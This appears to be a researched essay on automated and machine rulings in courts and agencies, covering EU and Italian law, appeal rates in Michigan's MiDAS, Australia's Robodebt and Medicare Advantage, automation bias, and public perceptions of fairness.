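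The ruling concerned credit, but its reasoning could affect courts that use human sign-off. If a judge approved 1,000 machine drafts a month and changed three, a debtor could argue that the judge draws strongly on the drafts, so the machine is really making the decision and Article 22 applies despite the signature. If that argument succeeded, the court could give the judge more time for each case, or it could admit that the rulings were automated, and parliament would have to pass a law with proper safeguards. For the debtor, an openly automated ruling with a free objection might be better than one signed by a judge who barely reviewed it.

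### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act instead regulates the software. It classes AI as "high-risk" if a court uses it to help research and interpret facts and law, or to help apply the law to a case. Similar uses in arbitration and other alternatives to court are also high-risk. Tools for purely administrative work, such as removing names from judgments, are not classed as high-risk.

The EU AI Act allows high-risk systems, but their makers must manage the risks, keep records and design the systems so that people can oversee them properly. Those people must be able to disregard or override a system's output, and the Act specifically mentions automation bias. A European version of the American AI Arbitrator or Shenzhen's system would have to meet these requirements.

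It is less clear whether the Act permits a machine ruling. The list of prohibited uses does not mention machine judges, but the preamble states that AI may support judges and should not replace them, and that the final decision must remain a human activity. Supporters of machine rulings could reply that the final decision is human if a judge hears the appeal. But if a tenant doesn't appeal, the machine's ruling is the final decision, so the more natural reading is that a person should decide first. A preamble helps courts interpret a law but does not impose duties of its own, and the question may stay open until someone challenges such a system in court.

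The EU's rules for this class of high-risk AI will not apply until 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. The EU postponed them through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which EUR-Lex's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) dates to 8 July 2026. One reason was that the technical standards were late. By October 2026, the standards bodies had published only one of them, on how companies that supply AI should manage quality.

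The Act also does not treat software as AI if it only carries out rules that people wrote, so the German payment order program probably falls outside it, and e-Court's largely administrative software might have too. A simple program that binds a debtor without any judge may be exempt from the Act's strictest duties, even though they will apply to a language model that helps a judge who reads every file. Article 22 of the GDPR does not distinguish between AI and rule-based software, so it matters more than the Act for the machine rulings that already exist.

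Non-binding guidance is also divided. Reiling describes principles that a Council of Europe commission adopted in 2018, under which a computer may not decide by itself and users must be able to depart from its answer easily. The Dutch Council of State, which advises the government on legislation, has taken a more permissive view of decisions by public authorities. It recommended that a human reconsider an automated decision when somebody objects to it, which assumes that a machine may make the first decision.

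### Italy's reservation for judges

Italy has the clearest rule. Article 15 of Law 132 of 2025, which has governed the use of AI in the courts since October of that year, reserves for the judge every decision on interpreting and applying the law, assessing facts and evidence, and issuing rulings. A machine therefore may not decide a case at first instance, even if the parties could appeal to a human judge.

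The Italian law divides the work by task. AI may help to organise the courts, simplify judicial work and carry out other administration, under rules from the justice ministry. Until the EU's AI Act applies in full, the ministry must also authorise experiments with AI in the ordinary courts. A judge could presumably use a model to summarise the tenant's emails or suggest wording, but would have to decide for herself who stained the carpet and what the legal consequences were.

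This would only partly protect the man in Leipzig if he lived in Milan. A judge would have to issue the payment order, and Italian judges must now check consumer contracts for unfair terms when issuing one. But the judge would be reading the same file, with the same record that a letter was delivered. The law also sets no minimum time for the judge's review. A judge who accepts every draft would formally comply, and the *SCHUFA* reasoning might then become relevant in Italy too.

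Two Italian companies that wanted a machine to decide their dispute could not easily get around the law through arbitration. Article 15 is about judges, but Italy's code of civil procedure bars anyone without full legal capacity from acting as an arbitrator. The rule long predates language models and was meant to exclude children and people under guardianship, but software has no legal capacity either.

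## Whether the right of appeal protects people in practice

How many wrong rulings survive depends on how many of the wronged people appeal and win, as in the earlier example of a machine with a 10% error rate. In general:

errors left = errors made × (1 − share of wronged people who appeal × share of those appeals that succeed)

Suppose a machine makes 10,000 rulings and gets 500 of them (5%) wrong. If 12% of the wronged people appeal and 80% of those appeals succeed, judges correct 48 errors and 452 remain. If 60% appeal instead, 260 remain. These inputs are illustrative, although 12% is the share of e-Court's defendants who responded to a claim.

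Fixing the machine can do more good than encouraging appeals. If its operator removed the cause of half the errors and 12% of people still appealed, 226 errors would remain, fewer than if 60% had appealed against the original machine's rulings. But the operator would first have to know about the errors, and courts usually count appeals rather than errors.

### What a high overturn rate leaves out

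A court's appeal statistics don't show how many wrong rulings go uncorrected. Suppose 1,000 people lose before a machine, 100 of them appeal and 80 win. If everyone with a good case appealed, the machine made 80 mistakes and judges corrected them all. If the people who appealed were no different from the rest, about 800 rulings were wrong and about 720 of those still stand.

To find out which is true, someone has to examine the 900 cases that nobody appealed. This rarely happens, but Michigan did it after a scandal.

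### Michigan's fraud findings

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) was a rule-based system that decided whether people had obtained unemployment benefits by fraud. Between October 2013 and August 2015, it made many of these findings without any official looking at the case. People could appeal the machine's rulings to a human judge, although the rulings came from a benefits agency rather than a court.

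*Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc*, an early decision by the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan in a lawsuit by people the system had accused, summarises their account of how it worked. The program spread a person's income for three months evenly over the weeks, so someone who earned $2,600 in one month and truthfully reported nothing for the other two would appear to have hidden $200 a week. The program then sent a multiple-choice questionnaire to the person's online account, which might be dormant because the benefits had ended long before. A wrong answer, or no answer within ten days, led to a finding of fraud. Justia's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), a summary of a later appeal ruling, also says that failing to return the questionnaire led to a fraud finding.

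The penalty was four times the overpayment, so a person who had received $1,000 too much owed $5,000. The person had 30 days to appeal to an administrative law judge, who hears disputes with government agencies.

In 2017 Michigan's unemployment agency finished reviewing 62,784 fraud findings that nobody had appealed. *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Talent Investment Agency, 2017) reports that the agency reversed 85% of the 40,195 findings the computer had made alone and 44% of the 22,589 in which the computer had referred the case to an investigator. SBAM, a business association, gives the total as 43,928 reversals, or about 70%.

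Only 4,955 cases from the same period, roughly 7% of the total, had been through an appeal. Judges upheld the fraud finding in 8% of appeals, according to the state auditor's figures in Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). If that rate held for all 4,955 cases, appeals corrected about 4,600 wrong findings, fewer than one in ten of the known errors, and missed almost 44,000.

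Judges rejected 92% of the findings they heard, while the agency reversed 70% of the others, so people with good cases may have been somewhat more likely to appeal. But treating a failure to appeal as a sign of guilt would still have been wrong more than twice as often as right.

The agency says most of the reversed rulings were wrong only about intent. People had received benefits they weren't entitled to, but hadn't meant to cheat. They could still owe the $1,000, but not the $4,000 penalty. The agency had an interest in describing the cases this way, but the distinction between overpayment and fraud is real.

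The appeals also did not stop the program from repeating its mistakes. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* describes the case of Robert Kester, a landscaping worker who had correctly told the agency that he had quit his job. The program issued a fraud finding against him anyway, apparently because it couldn't read the older record. In April 2014 a judge threw out the finding and blamed a "glitch" in MiDAS, and other judges soon reported similar problems. The program kept making findings without human supervision until August 2015, so other people whose records it couldn't read had to appeal too.

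Compensation took much longer. Carr (2024), in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, reports that in January 2024 a court approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people, who had waited nearly nine years.

A court would have been more neutral than the agency, which made the accusation, ruled on it and collected the penalty. In other respects, MiDAS was uncomfortably close to the proposals for machine rulings. Like a German payment order, it treated a person's silence as a reason to rule against them, and a human judge heard only the cases of people who objected in time.

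### One robodebt in two thousand

Australia's Robodebt scheme used similar arithmetic on a larger scale. From 2015 the welfare authorities took people's income from tax records, averaged it over fortnights and compared the result with what those people had reported. Anyone with a discrepancy had to explain it, usually online. Kyrou (2024), a senior Australian judge, said in the speech *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration* that in most instances no human took part. If the person didn't reply, the department assumed an overpayment and started to recover it.

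The method was unlawful because the department needed to know what people had actually earned each fortnight. Carney (2026), in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, counts 794,000 false debts against 526,000 people. About one debt in 2,000 reached the independent tribunal that reviewed welfare decisions. Nobody knows how many people gave up during the department's internal reviews.

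Kyrou instead counts 431 tribunal decisions between 2016 and 2022 that questioned the use of averaging, and about 114 that accepted it. Together, these 545 decisions would still amount to fewer than one for every 1,400 debts. The 114 acceptances are also evidence that people can lose an appeal against a method that is nearly always unlawful.

Carney blames the steps before the tribunal. People first had to ask the original decision-maker to reconsider and then go to a review officer. The department also avoided making a formal "decision", without which nobody could go to the tribunal at all. The tribunal itself charged nothing, held informal hearings and could decide the whole matter again, so an expensive or narrow appeal was not the cause.

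The department could then ignore the cases it lost. The tribunal's first-level rulings were unpublished, but a challenge by the department would have led to a public hearing. Kyrou quotes internal advice from 2018 against such a challenge because it would put the averaging method "squarely into the public arena". Carney, as a tribunal member, ruled in March 2017 that the method was unlawful, and the department neither appealed nor applied his reasoning to anyone else.

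Parliament has since required the new tribunal to publish its significant rulings and report systemic errors to ministers. Kyrou is confident that these and other changes would stop another Robodebt. Carney thinks they help but are not enough, because so few errors reach the tribunal. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* quotes the official inquiry's view that the government could have avoided much of the hardship Robodebt caused by following the earlier tribunal rulings or challenging them in court.

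On 23 June 2026 the Federal Court approved a further 475 million Australian dollars in compensation, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. Only people who registered by May 2026 can receive it, and The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that about 125,000 did. If most of the 526,000 people with false debts were eligible, roughly three-quarters of them didn't claim compensation they could have received by registering.

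The department acted more like a creditor with the power to take a debtor's tax refund than like a court. The tribunal offered a free, fresh hearing before a human, as defenders of machine rulings usually recommend, but hardly anyone got that far.

### Health insurers that reverse themselves

The most recent large figures come from American health insurance. Medicare Advantage plans are private insurance funded by the US government, mostly for people over 65, and insurers must approve some care in advance, especially expensive care. KFF, a health policy research organisation, reports in *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) that insurers wholly or partly denied 4.1 million requests that year. Patients and their doctors appealed 11.5% of those denials, and insurers wholly or partly reversed 80.7% of the denials that were appealed.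 Insurers therefore reversed around 380,000 denials, while about 3.6 million were never appealed.

These mass decisions aren't necessarily machine rulings. Some insurers use AI to review requests, but the figures don't separate those cases from the ones staff decided.

In June 2024, people appealed 18% of insurers' denials of admission to a nursing facility after a hospital stay, and insurers reversed 95% of those, according to *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, a report by the US health department's inspector general. The inspector general concluded that insurers had refused some people care they needed, and was concerned about the denials nobody had appealed.

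That concern is reasonable, but the 95% is not an error rate. Some initial requests may have lacked a document that the doctor later sent with the appeal. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) suggests another explanation. If the insurer rejects an appeal, the case goes to an independent reviewer, and losing there lowers the plan's official quality rating. An insurer that expects few appeals may prefer to grant the ones it receives, whatever it thinks of their merits.

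Long-term care hospitals cost far more than nursing facilities. People refused a long-term care hospital appealed 36% of denials, twice the rate for nursing facilities, but won only 36% of those appeals, a much lower success rate. People seem to appeal more often when the stakes are higher, including when their cases are weaker.

KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports a lower reversal rate of 67% for 2025. This figure covers only non-urgent requests to the largest insurers, so the lower rate doesn't necessarily mean that insurers have become stricter. The model can't use the new figures because the rules didn't require insurers to publish how many denials people had appealed.

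This scheme is the least like a court of the three, because the insurer decides whether to spend its own money and also hears the first appeal. Unlike a tenant in a small claim, a patient can have a doctor's office appeal for them, but nearly nine in ten denials still go unappealed.

| Scheme | Share that people appealed | Result of the appeals | Who heard them |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiDAS, 2013–15 | About 7% of fraud findings | Judges upheld the finding in 8% | An administrative law judge |
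| Robodebt | About 0.05% of debts reached the tribunal | 431 decisions questioned averaging; about 114 accepted it | An independent tribunal, after internal reviews |
| Medicare Advantage, 2024 | 11.5% of denials | Insurers reversed 80.7%, wholly or in part | The insurer, then an independent reviewer |

### Why people let a wrong ruling stand

Some people don't appeal because they know the ruling is right, but others learn of it too late. Patti Jo Cahoo, the named plaintiff in the Michigan lawsuit, says she learned of a 2014 fraud finding only in 2015, when she applied for benefits again. According to the complaint, staff told people like her that the deadline had passed, and the agency left more than 90% of phone calls about appeals unanswered. People also have no reason to hurry if they mistake a fraud accusation for a routine query, and a judgment on FindLaw found that the agency's forms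 didn't adequately tell people they were accused of fraud.

People who understand the letter still have to decide whether an appeal is worth it. Suppose the tenant's former landlord claims 400 euros for cleaning, and the machine wrongly rules for him. She pays a 50-euro fee to appeal, which she gets back if she wins. She also spends eight hours on the case and values her time at 15 euros an hour, so she loses 120 euros' worth of time even if she wins. If she loses, she also pays 200 euros towards his costs. These figures are invented but reasonable.

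If she thinks she has an 80% chance of winning, the appeal is worth 0.8 × 400 − 0.2 × 250 − 120 = 150 euros to her, so she should bring it. If she puts her chances at 50%, the appeal is worth −45 euros, and she would do better to pay. She needs to be about 57% sure of winning. If the claim were for 4,000 euros and the costs were the same, a 9% chance of winning would be enough.

So a tenant who is in the right can sensibly decide not to appeal, because she doesn't know how a judge will rule and the decision against her has probably made her less confident. The calculation also leaves out the fear of losing 250 euros that she may not have. For someone with little in the bank, a small risk of a bill she can't pay can outweigh a good chance of saving 400 euros.

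Making the appeal free would help, but she would still need to be 53% sure of winning, because the fee is the smallest of her costs. If she also didn't have to pay the landlord's costs, the figure would fall to 30%. British Columbia made small claims decisions harder to challenge when it replaced the new hearing with judicial review, and far fewer people then challenged them.

In Germany, people can object for free and without giving reasons, which removes most of the effort at the first step. Even there, objections appear to be uncommon.

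### The person who hears the appeal

The model also depends on how often wronged people who appeal win. A judge who trusts the machine too much could make the appeal worthless.

Experiments on automation bias give some grounds for concern. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students perform a simulated flight task, some of them with a computer aid that was usually right. Those with the aid missed events that it failed to flag, and sometimes followed its advice even when instruments they knew to be reliable contradicted it. In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019), Green and Chen asked people to make predictions about criminal defendants and loan applicants with the help of a risk score. The participants couldn't tell how accurate the score was, and didn't rely on it more when it was more accurate.

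But the effect doesn't always appear. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, gave participants in the Netherlands identical advice, telling some that it came from an algorithm and others from a human expert. They found no sign that people deferred more to the algorithm. Perhaps people tend to accept advice from any source that seems competent, so a judge might defer to a junior colleague's ruling as readily as to a machine's.

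A number can also influence people who have good reason to ignore it. In *Playing Dice With Criminal Sentences* (2006), Englich, Mussweiler and Strack had German legal professionals roll loaded dice before proposing a sentence for a shoplifter. Those who rolled a high number proposed about eight months on average, and those who rolled a low one about five. If a dice roll can influence a sentence, a machine's figure of 400 euros can probably influence a judge. Under British Columbia's old procedure, the judge learned of the tribunal's decision only at the end of the new trial, which was a simple precaution against this influence.

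None of these experiments involved an appeal. A judge signing a stack of drafts has little reason to suspect any of them, whereas a judge hearing an appeal has someone in front of her explaining what the machine got wrong. Michigan's judges upheld only 8% of the fraud findings that reached them, so they showed little deference to the machine. The investigators who handled cases before anyone had complained did worse, and the agency later reversed 44% of the findings they had been involved in. The comparison is rough because those cases may have been harder than the ones the computer finished alone. Still, automation bias looks like a bigger problem for human sign-off than for appeals.

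### Green's objection

Ben Green, who studies government algorithms at the University of Michigan, thinks promising human oversight can do harm. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policies that call for people to oversee such systems. Green argues that people are mostly unable to do what these policies expect of them, so the policies make faulty systems look acceptable and let governments and software companies shift blame to the person who was supposed to catch the mistake. He proposes that an agency show that using an algorithm is appropriate, produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit both to public scrutiny before using the algorithm.

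Green writes mainly about officials who use an algorithm's output to make decisions, but his argument about legitimacy applies at least as well to appeals heard by judges. A minister could have defended Robodebt by saying, truthfully, that anyone could challenge a debt before an independent tribunal free of charge. The figure of one in 2,000 became known only after a class action and a royal commission.

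Under his remedy, a government that had to prove all this in advance would introduce fewer systems, and some of those it never introduced would have spared people a long wait. That tradeoff seems fair when a system can take money from people who haven't answered a letter, but the requirement would be excessive for a tool that calculates deadlines.

### The case for a right to contest

In *The Right to Contest AI* (2021), Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban argue that people should be able to contest significant decisions that an AI makes about them, partly because a challenge can correct errors and partly because it treats the person as someone whose side of the story counts. Much of the article is about how to design an adequate right to contest, drawing on procedures that already handle many disputes, such as those over credit card bills. An American cardholder who disputes a charge in time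 can withhold that amount while the card company investigates.

This position can hold even if few people appeal. Kester's appeal did little for other people in Michigan, but it cleared him of fraud. The judges' rulings also documented the fault as early as 2014, and lawyers and journalists later used them against the agency. If the state had abolished appeals because so few people brought them, the fault would have been harder to prove. Green and his opponents disagree less than they first appear to, because a government can test a system before using it and still let people challenge the results.

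Defenders of machine rulings also reply that ordinary courts have the same weakness. More than nine in ten county court judgments in England and Wales are default judgments, and most of those defendants don't challenge them either. In Los Angeles, where people decided the cases, the audit of debt cases found serious mistakes. Defenders argue that it would be unfair to demand that everyone wronged by a machine appeal when nobody expects this of people wronged by a court.

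This is a good argument against comparing machines with an ideal court, but it doesn't make machines and human procedures equivalent. Human procedures are slow, which limits the damage a mistake can do. According to Carney, Robodebt produced 20,000 debts a week, while staff had previously calculated about 20,000 a year. An official who misunderstood averaging would have needed decades to do what the program did in a year. Appeals that adequately protect people from human mistakes may be hopeless when a machine makes decisions this much faster.

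### Chatbots and the judges' workload

AI could also help people appeal. A chatbot can explain a ruling, find the deadline and draft the grounds in a few minutes. Even a simple one can apparently win many appeals where cases are alike. In 2016 The Guardian reported that DoNotPay, a free chatbot that asked drivers a few questions and wrote their appeals, had helped to overturn 160,000 of 250,000 parking tickets in London and New York. Those numbers came from its founder, and the US Federal Trade Commission later took action against the company for advertising a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it was as good as a human lawyer.

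If a chatbot cut the tenant's work from eight hours to one, she would need to be 41% sure of winning instead of 57%. That is an improvement, but she would still face the fee and the landlord's costs. A chatbot also can't help her with a ruling she doesn't know about, unless she has given it access to her post.

There is little evidence yet that AI has made people more likely to appeal. The share of Medicare Advantage denials that people appealed rose from 7.5% in 2019 to 11.7% in 2023, but was 11.5% in 2024, when chatbots were already in wide use. Models have become much better since then, and later figures may be very different.

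If take-up rises, judges could face more appeals than they can handle. Michigan had a backlog of more than 26,000 unemployment appeals in April 2015, according to FOX 17 (2016). The backlog included other benefit disputes and had begun to grow before MiDAS started, so the program was not the only cause. But people were appealing only about 7% of the fraud findings at the time. If they had appealed 60%, those findings alone would have produced about 40,000 appeals.

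The judges' workload depends on who appeals. If 60% of the wronged people and 10% of the other losers appeal against the 10,000 rulings, judges hear 1,250 cases. If 60% of all losers appeal, judges hear 6,000. In both cases 260 errors remain, so the additional 4,750 hearings only delay the 300 appellants with good cases.

A court could discourage weak appeals with deposits and penalties, as British Columbia did, but these also put off tenants who are right but only 50% sure of it. It could use software to sort the appeals and quickly reject some, but the people it rejected would then have lost to a machine twice. When many appeals raise the same point, it is better to decide that point once and correct all the rulings it affects. Australia's new tribunal has a senior panel whose decisions other members must take into account. In 2017, one published ruling against averaging might have made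 hundreds of thousands of appeals unnecessary.

### What a real right of appeal needs

The evidence suggests seven tests for whether a right of appeal is more than nominal:

- The notice reaches the person and tells her plainly what the ruling is and how to challenge it. MiDAS sent questionnaires to dormant accounts, and its forms didn't make the accusation clear.
- The deadline allows for people who find out late. British Columbia's tribunal grants most requests to cancel default decisions, usually because the person never received the notice.
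- She can reach an independent decision-maker in one cheap step. Robodebt's tribunal was free, but the internal reviews and the missing "decision" kept people away from it.
- Losing an honest appeal doesn't ruin her. In the 400-euro example, the landlord's costs deter the tenant more than the fee does.
- Nobody collects the money until the time for appealing has passed and any appeal is over. In Michigan, people said they first heard of a fraud finding when the state seized their tax refunds.
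- A person decides the case afresh, and the side that wants the money has to prove its claim. Robodebt left people to disprove a figure that the department had no lawful basis for.
- The operator has to correct the system when appeals reveal a fault. Judges had identified the problem with MiDAS more than a year before the agency stopped using it unsupervised.

A scheme could pass all seven and still leave many errors uncorrected, because some people will never appeal. The remedy is to check rulings that nobody challenged, as Michigan did, but to do it before there is a scandal. This needn't take much time. If judges spent an hour on each of 300 unchallenged rulings, chosen at random from 10,000, and found 15 of them wrong, the error rate among all 10,000 would probably be between about 3% and 8%. The check would take 300 hours and would let the court estimate how often unchallenged rulings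 are wrong, which it can't learn from appeals.

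## Whether machine justice would fall mainly on poorer people

A court that rechecked a random sample of unchallenged rulings could also find out who was living with the mistakes. Critics of machine justice expect it to be mostly poorer people, for three separate reasons:

- Courts would automate debts and small claims, which are the cases poorer people tend to face, and keep judges for larger disputes.
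- Even if everyone got a machine ruling, poorer people would find it harder to take their case to a judge.
- A machine hearing treats a person with less respect than a human one, even when the result is right.

Any of these claims could be true without the others. Even if a machine ruled on every case in the country, poor people could still find it harder than others to appeal its rulings, and someone who finds machine hearings disrespectful would still find them disrespectful if the machine never made a mistake.

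### Who sues whom

Most of the evidence comes from debt cases in the United States, where creditors filed up to 4.7 million in 2022, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Debt Collection Lawsuits Surge to Pre-Pandemic Highs* (2025). Filings rose sharply over the next two years. In the eight states whose 2023 figures Pew Charitable Trusts (2024) analysed, about one person in 20 faced a debt lawsuit.

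GBH News' *Consumer debt collection cases spike 60% in two years in Mass. courts* (2026) reports that creditors filed 146,000 consumer debt cases in Massachusetts in 2025. Nine companies filed more than three-quarters of them, mostly in small claims court. The top three, which all buy up old debts, filed more than half of the state's total.

People sued over debts tend to live in poorer areas. In Nashville, Sycamore Institute's *Debt Collection Lawsuits in Davidson County* (2024) found the highest rates of lawsuits in zip codes where people had lower incomes and less education. The institute had no details about individual defendants, so creditors could have been suing the better-off residents of those areas, though that seems unlikely. In the UK and Ireland, courts gave about 1.02 million judgments against consumers in 2025, and the median judgment fell towards £500, according to Credit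 Connect's *County Court judgment volumes hit highest levels since 2019* (2026). Many of these people probably can't afford to pay off their judgments, and McAteer (2025), who chairs the body that keeps the official register, notes that few do, particularly in London.

Poverty doesn't fully explain who gets sued over debt. Debt Collection Lab's *California Debt Collection Lawsuits, Geography, Credit, and Race/Ethnicity* found that people in heavily Hispanic zip codes had among the fewest debts in collection, yet creditors sued them at more than twice the rate of their White counterparts. The type of lender may be part of the reason. Debt Collection Lab's *The Unequal Burden of Debt Claims* found that store card companies and lenders offering high-risk car loans sued non-White borrowers more often than White ones. A machine that treated every claim identically would leave this inequality in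 place, because the inequality arises when companies decide whom to sue.

A small debt can also have serious consequences. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Debt Collection Lawsuits Continue to Flood State and Local Courts* (2026) describes a woman in Michigan who lost a quarter of her wages for more than eight weeks over a five-year-old utility bill she hadn't known about. In Virginia, courts issued arrest warrants against 582 people for missing a court date in debt lawsuits between 2019 and 2023, according to the Virginia Poverty Law Center (2025). These weren't necessarily the larger cases.

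If courts automate debt cases first, as Germany did and as e-Court did with Dutch insurance premiums, machine rulings will fall disproportionately on people with little money. The worry is weaker for other candidates for automation. Rich people also get parking tickets, and the AI Arbitrator's first users are building firms. Maclachlan (2026), in *Will AI create a K-shaped future for ADR?*, expects AI to reshape the bottom of the arbitration market while companies at the top pay for experienced humans and custom procedures. But the bottom of that market can include disputes over $90,000, which are unlikely to involve poor people.

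### Who answers and who appeals

It is hard to find research that compares how often richer and poorer people appeal against the same kind of ruling, or that isolates the effect of digital skills. The nearest evidence is about who responds to a lawsuit at all.

In the California sample, which included only defendants the creditor had formally notified, 70% lost by default. The rate was 67% for White defendants and 74% for Black defendants, and income could not fully explain such differences. But this seven-point gap is small compared with the 67% default rate among White defendants, and the larger inequality is between defendants of any background and the companies that sue them. Debt collectors have lawyers, but 95% to 99% of defendants in California do not, according to Debt Collection Lab's *One-Sided Litigation*.

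Lawyers seem to help defendants. Pew Charitable Trusts' *How Debt Collectors Are Transforming the Business of State Courts* (2020) cites studies from several places in which defendants with a lawyer were more likely to win outright or settle. Some of the difference may be because lawyers prefer to take strong cases.

The reasons people give for staying away from court also suggest that money matters. GBH News lists fear, work, childcare, letters that never arrive, and not recognising the name of the company that bought the debt. A cleaner on an hourly wage loses pay by going to court, while an office worker can take the morning off. An online procedure would help the cleaner with that if she has a reliable connection and can scan a receipt. e-Court's procedure was online, and Dutch debt advisers said many of their clients couldn't manage it.

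If the rate of appeal does differ by income, a machine that is equally accurate for rich and poor will still produce unequal results. In an invented example, a richer and a poorer group of 1,000 people each receive 50 wrong rulings. In the richer group 60% of those wronged appeal, in the poorer group 12% do, and judges correct 80% of the errors that reach them. The richer group is left with 26 wrong rulings and the poorer group with about 45. Any difference in the rate of appeal would likewise leave more wrong rulings in the group that appeals less.

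The gap could also grow. If the operator improves the software by studying the rulings that judges overturn, it will mostly fix mistakes that affect people who appeal. An error in reading payslips from two part-time jobs might go uncorrected for years because the people it affects don't have time to appeal.

*Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* raises the further problem of how to stop people who understand AI from gaining an unfair advantage over those who don't. A company that files 10,000 claims a year can learn which wording the machine accepts, but a cleaner will probably deal with the machine only once and have little chance to learn this.

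### How fair a machine judge seems

The objection about respect is partly philosophical. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron describes law as "a mode of governing people that treats them with respect", because it assumes they have their own view of how a rule applies to them. On this account, a hearing matters even if it doesn't change the result. A debtor who explains to a machine why she stopped paying may get the right ruling even though no person listened to her.

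Researchers can test whether people think that is unfair, though not whether it is disrespectful. *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) reports two experiments in the United States that did so. In the first, 1,710 people each read a story about a man called John who loses his case. John wants a refund for a $2,500 camera with a smudge on the lens, bail on a drugs charge, or a lighter sentence for manslaughter. The decision-maker is either a human or an algorithm, both described as highly competent. John either gets a hearing or doesn't. In a hearing with the algorithm, he speaks to a computer that transcribes what he says. The decision-maker's reasoning is either easy to follow, like a flowchart, or too complex to explain simply.

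Participants rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7. Replacing the human with an algorithm lowered the rating by 0.47 points on average, while a hearing and an understandable decision each raised it by 0.30. The second experiment used only the bail story, with 5,086 people. There, the algorithm lowered the rating by 0.58 points, a hearing raised it by 0.29 and an understandable decision raised it by 0.30.

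Together, the two improvements raised perceived fairness about as much as having a human judge did, so an algorithm that gives John a hearing and a clear explanation should seem roughly as fair as a human who does neither. Chen and colleagues call this "algorithmic offsetting". A human judge who did both would still be rated about half a point fairer than the algorithm.

The experiments found no clear evidence that a hearing before an algorithm was worth less than a hearing before a human. The estimated value was lower for the algorithm in both experiments, though, so there may be a modest difference that the samples were too small to establish.

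The kind of case affected perceived fairness more than whether a human or an algorithm decided it. In the first experiment, a human arbitrator deciding the camera refund scored about 3.6, whereas an algorithm deciding bail scored about 4.2. Having a human decide did not make the consumer dispute seem fair, perhaps because participants disliked the shop's terms, which forced John into arbitration, or because they believed him about the smudge.

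The second experiment also looked at why people rated the algorithm lower. Beliefs about its accuracy accounted for 29% of the gap and beliefs about its thoroughness for 27%. Doubts about whether it had understood John's perspective accounted for 12%, and doubts about whether he had been able to present his case accounted for only 2%. If that is right, people object to machine judges mainly because they expect more mistakes, and the objection should fade as the machines improve. But Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the calculation depends on strong assumptions that nobody can check. Participants were also judging somebody else's case, and people who have just lost their own may care more about having been heard.

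(Their article also repeats the false story that Estonia was piloting a robot judge, but nothing in the experiments depends on it.)

A sufficiently specific explanation may matter more than the hearing. Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, asked 4,250 people in Germany about three official decisions: a refugee's request to move near his sister, a daycare place and a university application. Some participants got no reasons, some read only that the decision followed the applicable regulations, and some saw the general criteria. Others learned how the criteria applied to that person, or what would have changed the decision. Only reasons about the individual case made decisions seem much fairer. They helped automated decisions more than human ones, and in some cases effectively closed the gap in perceived fairness between the two.

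None of these were court cases, but the lesson easily applies to a debt claim. The cleaner would learn nothing from a ruling that read only "The claim is justified under the applicable rules." If it read "You owe 600 euros because there is no record of payments for March and April," she would know which receipts to look for, which would also help her decide whether to appeal. Software can write such a sentence in every case at almost no cost, which a busy judge can't.

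### What a human signature adds

People are also easily reassured by a human who does very little. In two experiments with 7,651 participants, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (*Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, 2026) compared a human, an algorithm, and a human who consults an algorithm's recommendation but has the final say. Participants considered the last arrangement as fair as a human deciding alone, even when the human barely checked the recommendation. The researchers warn of "human-washing", in which a token human makes a bad automated procedure look legitimate.

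A government could therefore create a two-tier system by giving poorer people machine decisions that a human signs in a hurry, and the public might see nothing wrong with it. The public might also accept the 1,000 drafts on the desk of Vos's imaginary judge.

The reassurance was complete among White and conservative participants but only partial among Black liberals. An earlier version of the study, which the Amsterdam research centre ACLE (2025) summarised, found that Black participants saw a smaller difference between human and robot courts to begin with. Fine, Berthelot and Marsh (2025), in *Public Perceptions of Judges' Use of AI Tools in Courtroom Decision-Making*, report something similar from an experiment with 1,800 people. Participants generally considered judges who relied on their own expertise more legitimate than judges who used AI, but Black participants trusted the AI-assisted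 decisions more than White and Hispanic participants did.

A plausible explanation is that people who expect unfair treatment from human judges have less to lose from a machine. Fine and colleagues cite a survey in which 84% of Black adults said that courts and police treated Black people less fairly than White people. The Volokh Conspiracy adds that nobody has to worry that an AI judge is friends with the other side's lawyer or wants to be re-elected. It would be presumptuous to reject machine judges out of respect for people who might prefer them.

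These experiments don't establish what poorer people think, however, because race is not the same as income. They also tested humans signing off a recommendation, not a machine ruling that the loser can appeal to a judge. It is unclear whether simply having a right to appeal would reassure people as easily as a human signature does, and this matters quite a lot for the designs that Vos and others have proposed.

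### Compared with what they have now

The strongest reply to all three worries is that poorer people seldom get the human hearing a machine would supposedly take away. Where no human reads the files, a machine that read them all would be an improvement. In Massachusetts, 56% of debt cases in 2025 ended in default judgments. Alexa Rosenbloom, who directs a consumer law clinic at Harvard, told GBH News that the decision-maker usually "rubber stamps" whatever the creditor asks for. California, Connecticut and Minnesota require creditors to file documents proving the debt, but research cited by Pew Charitable Trusts suggests that courts there may not check them thoroughly.

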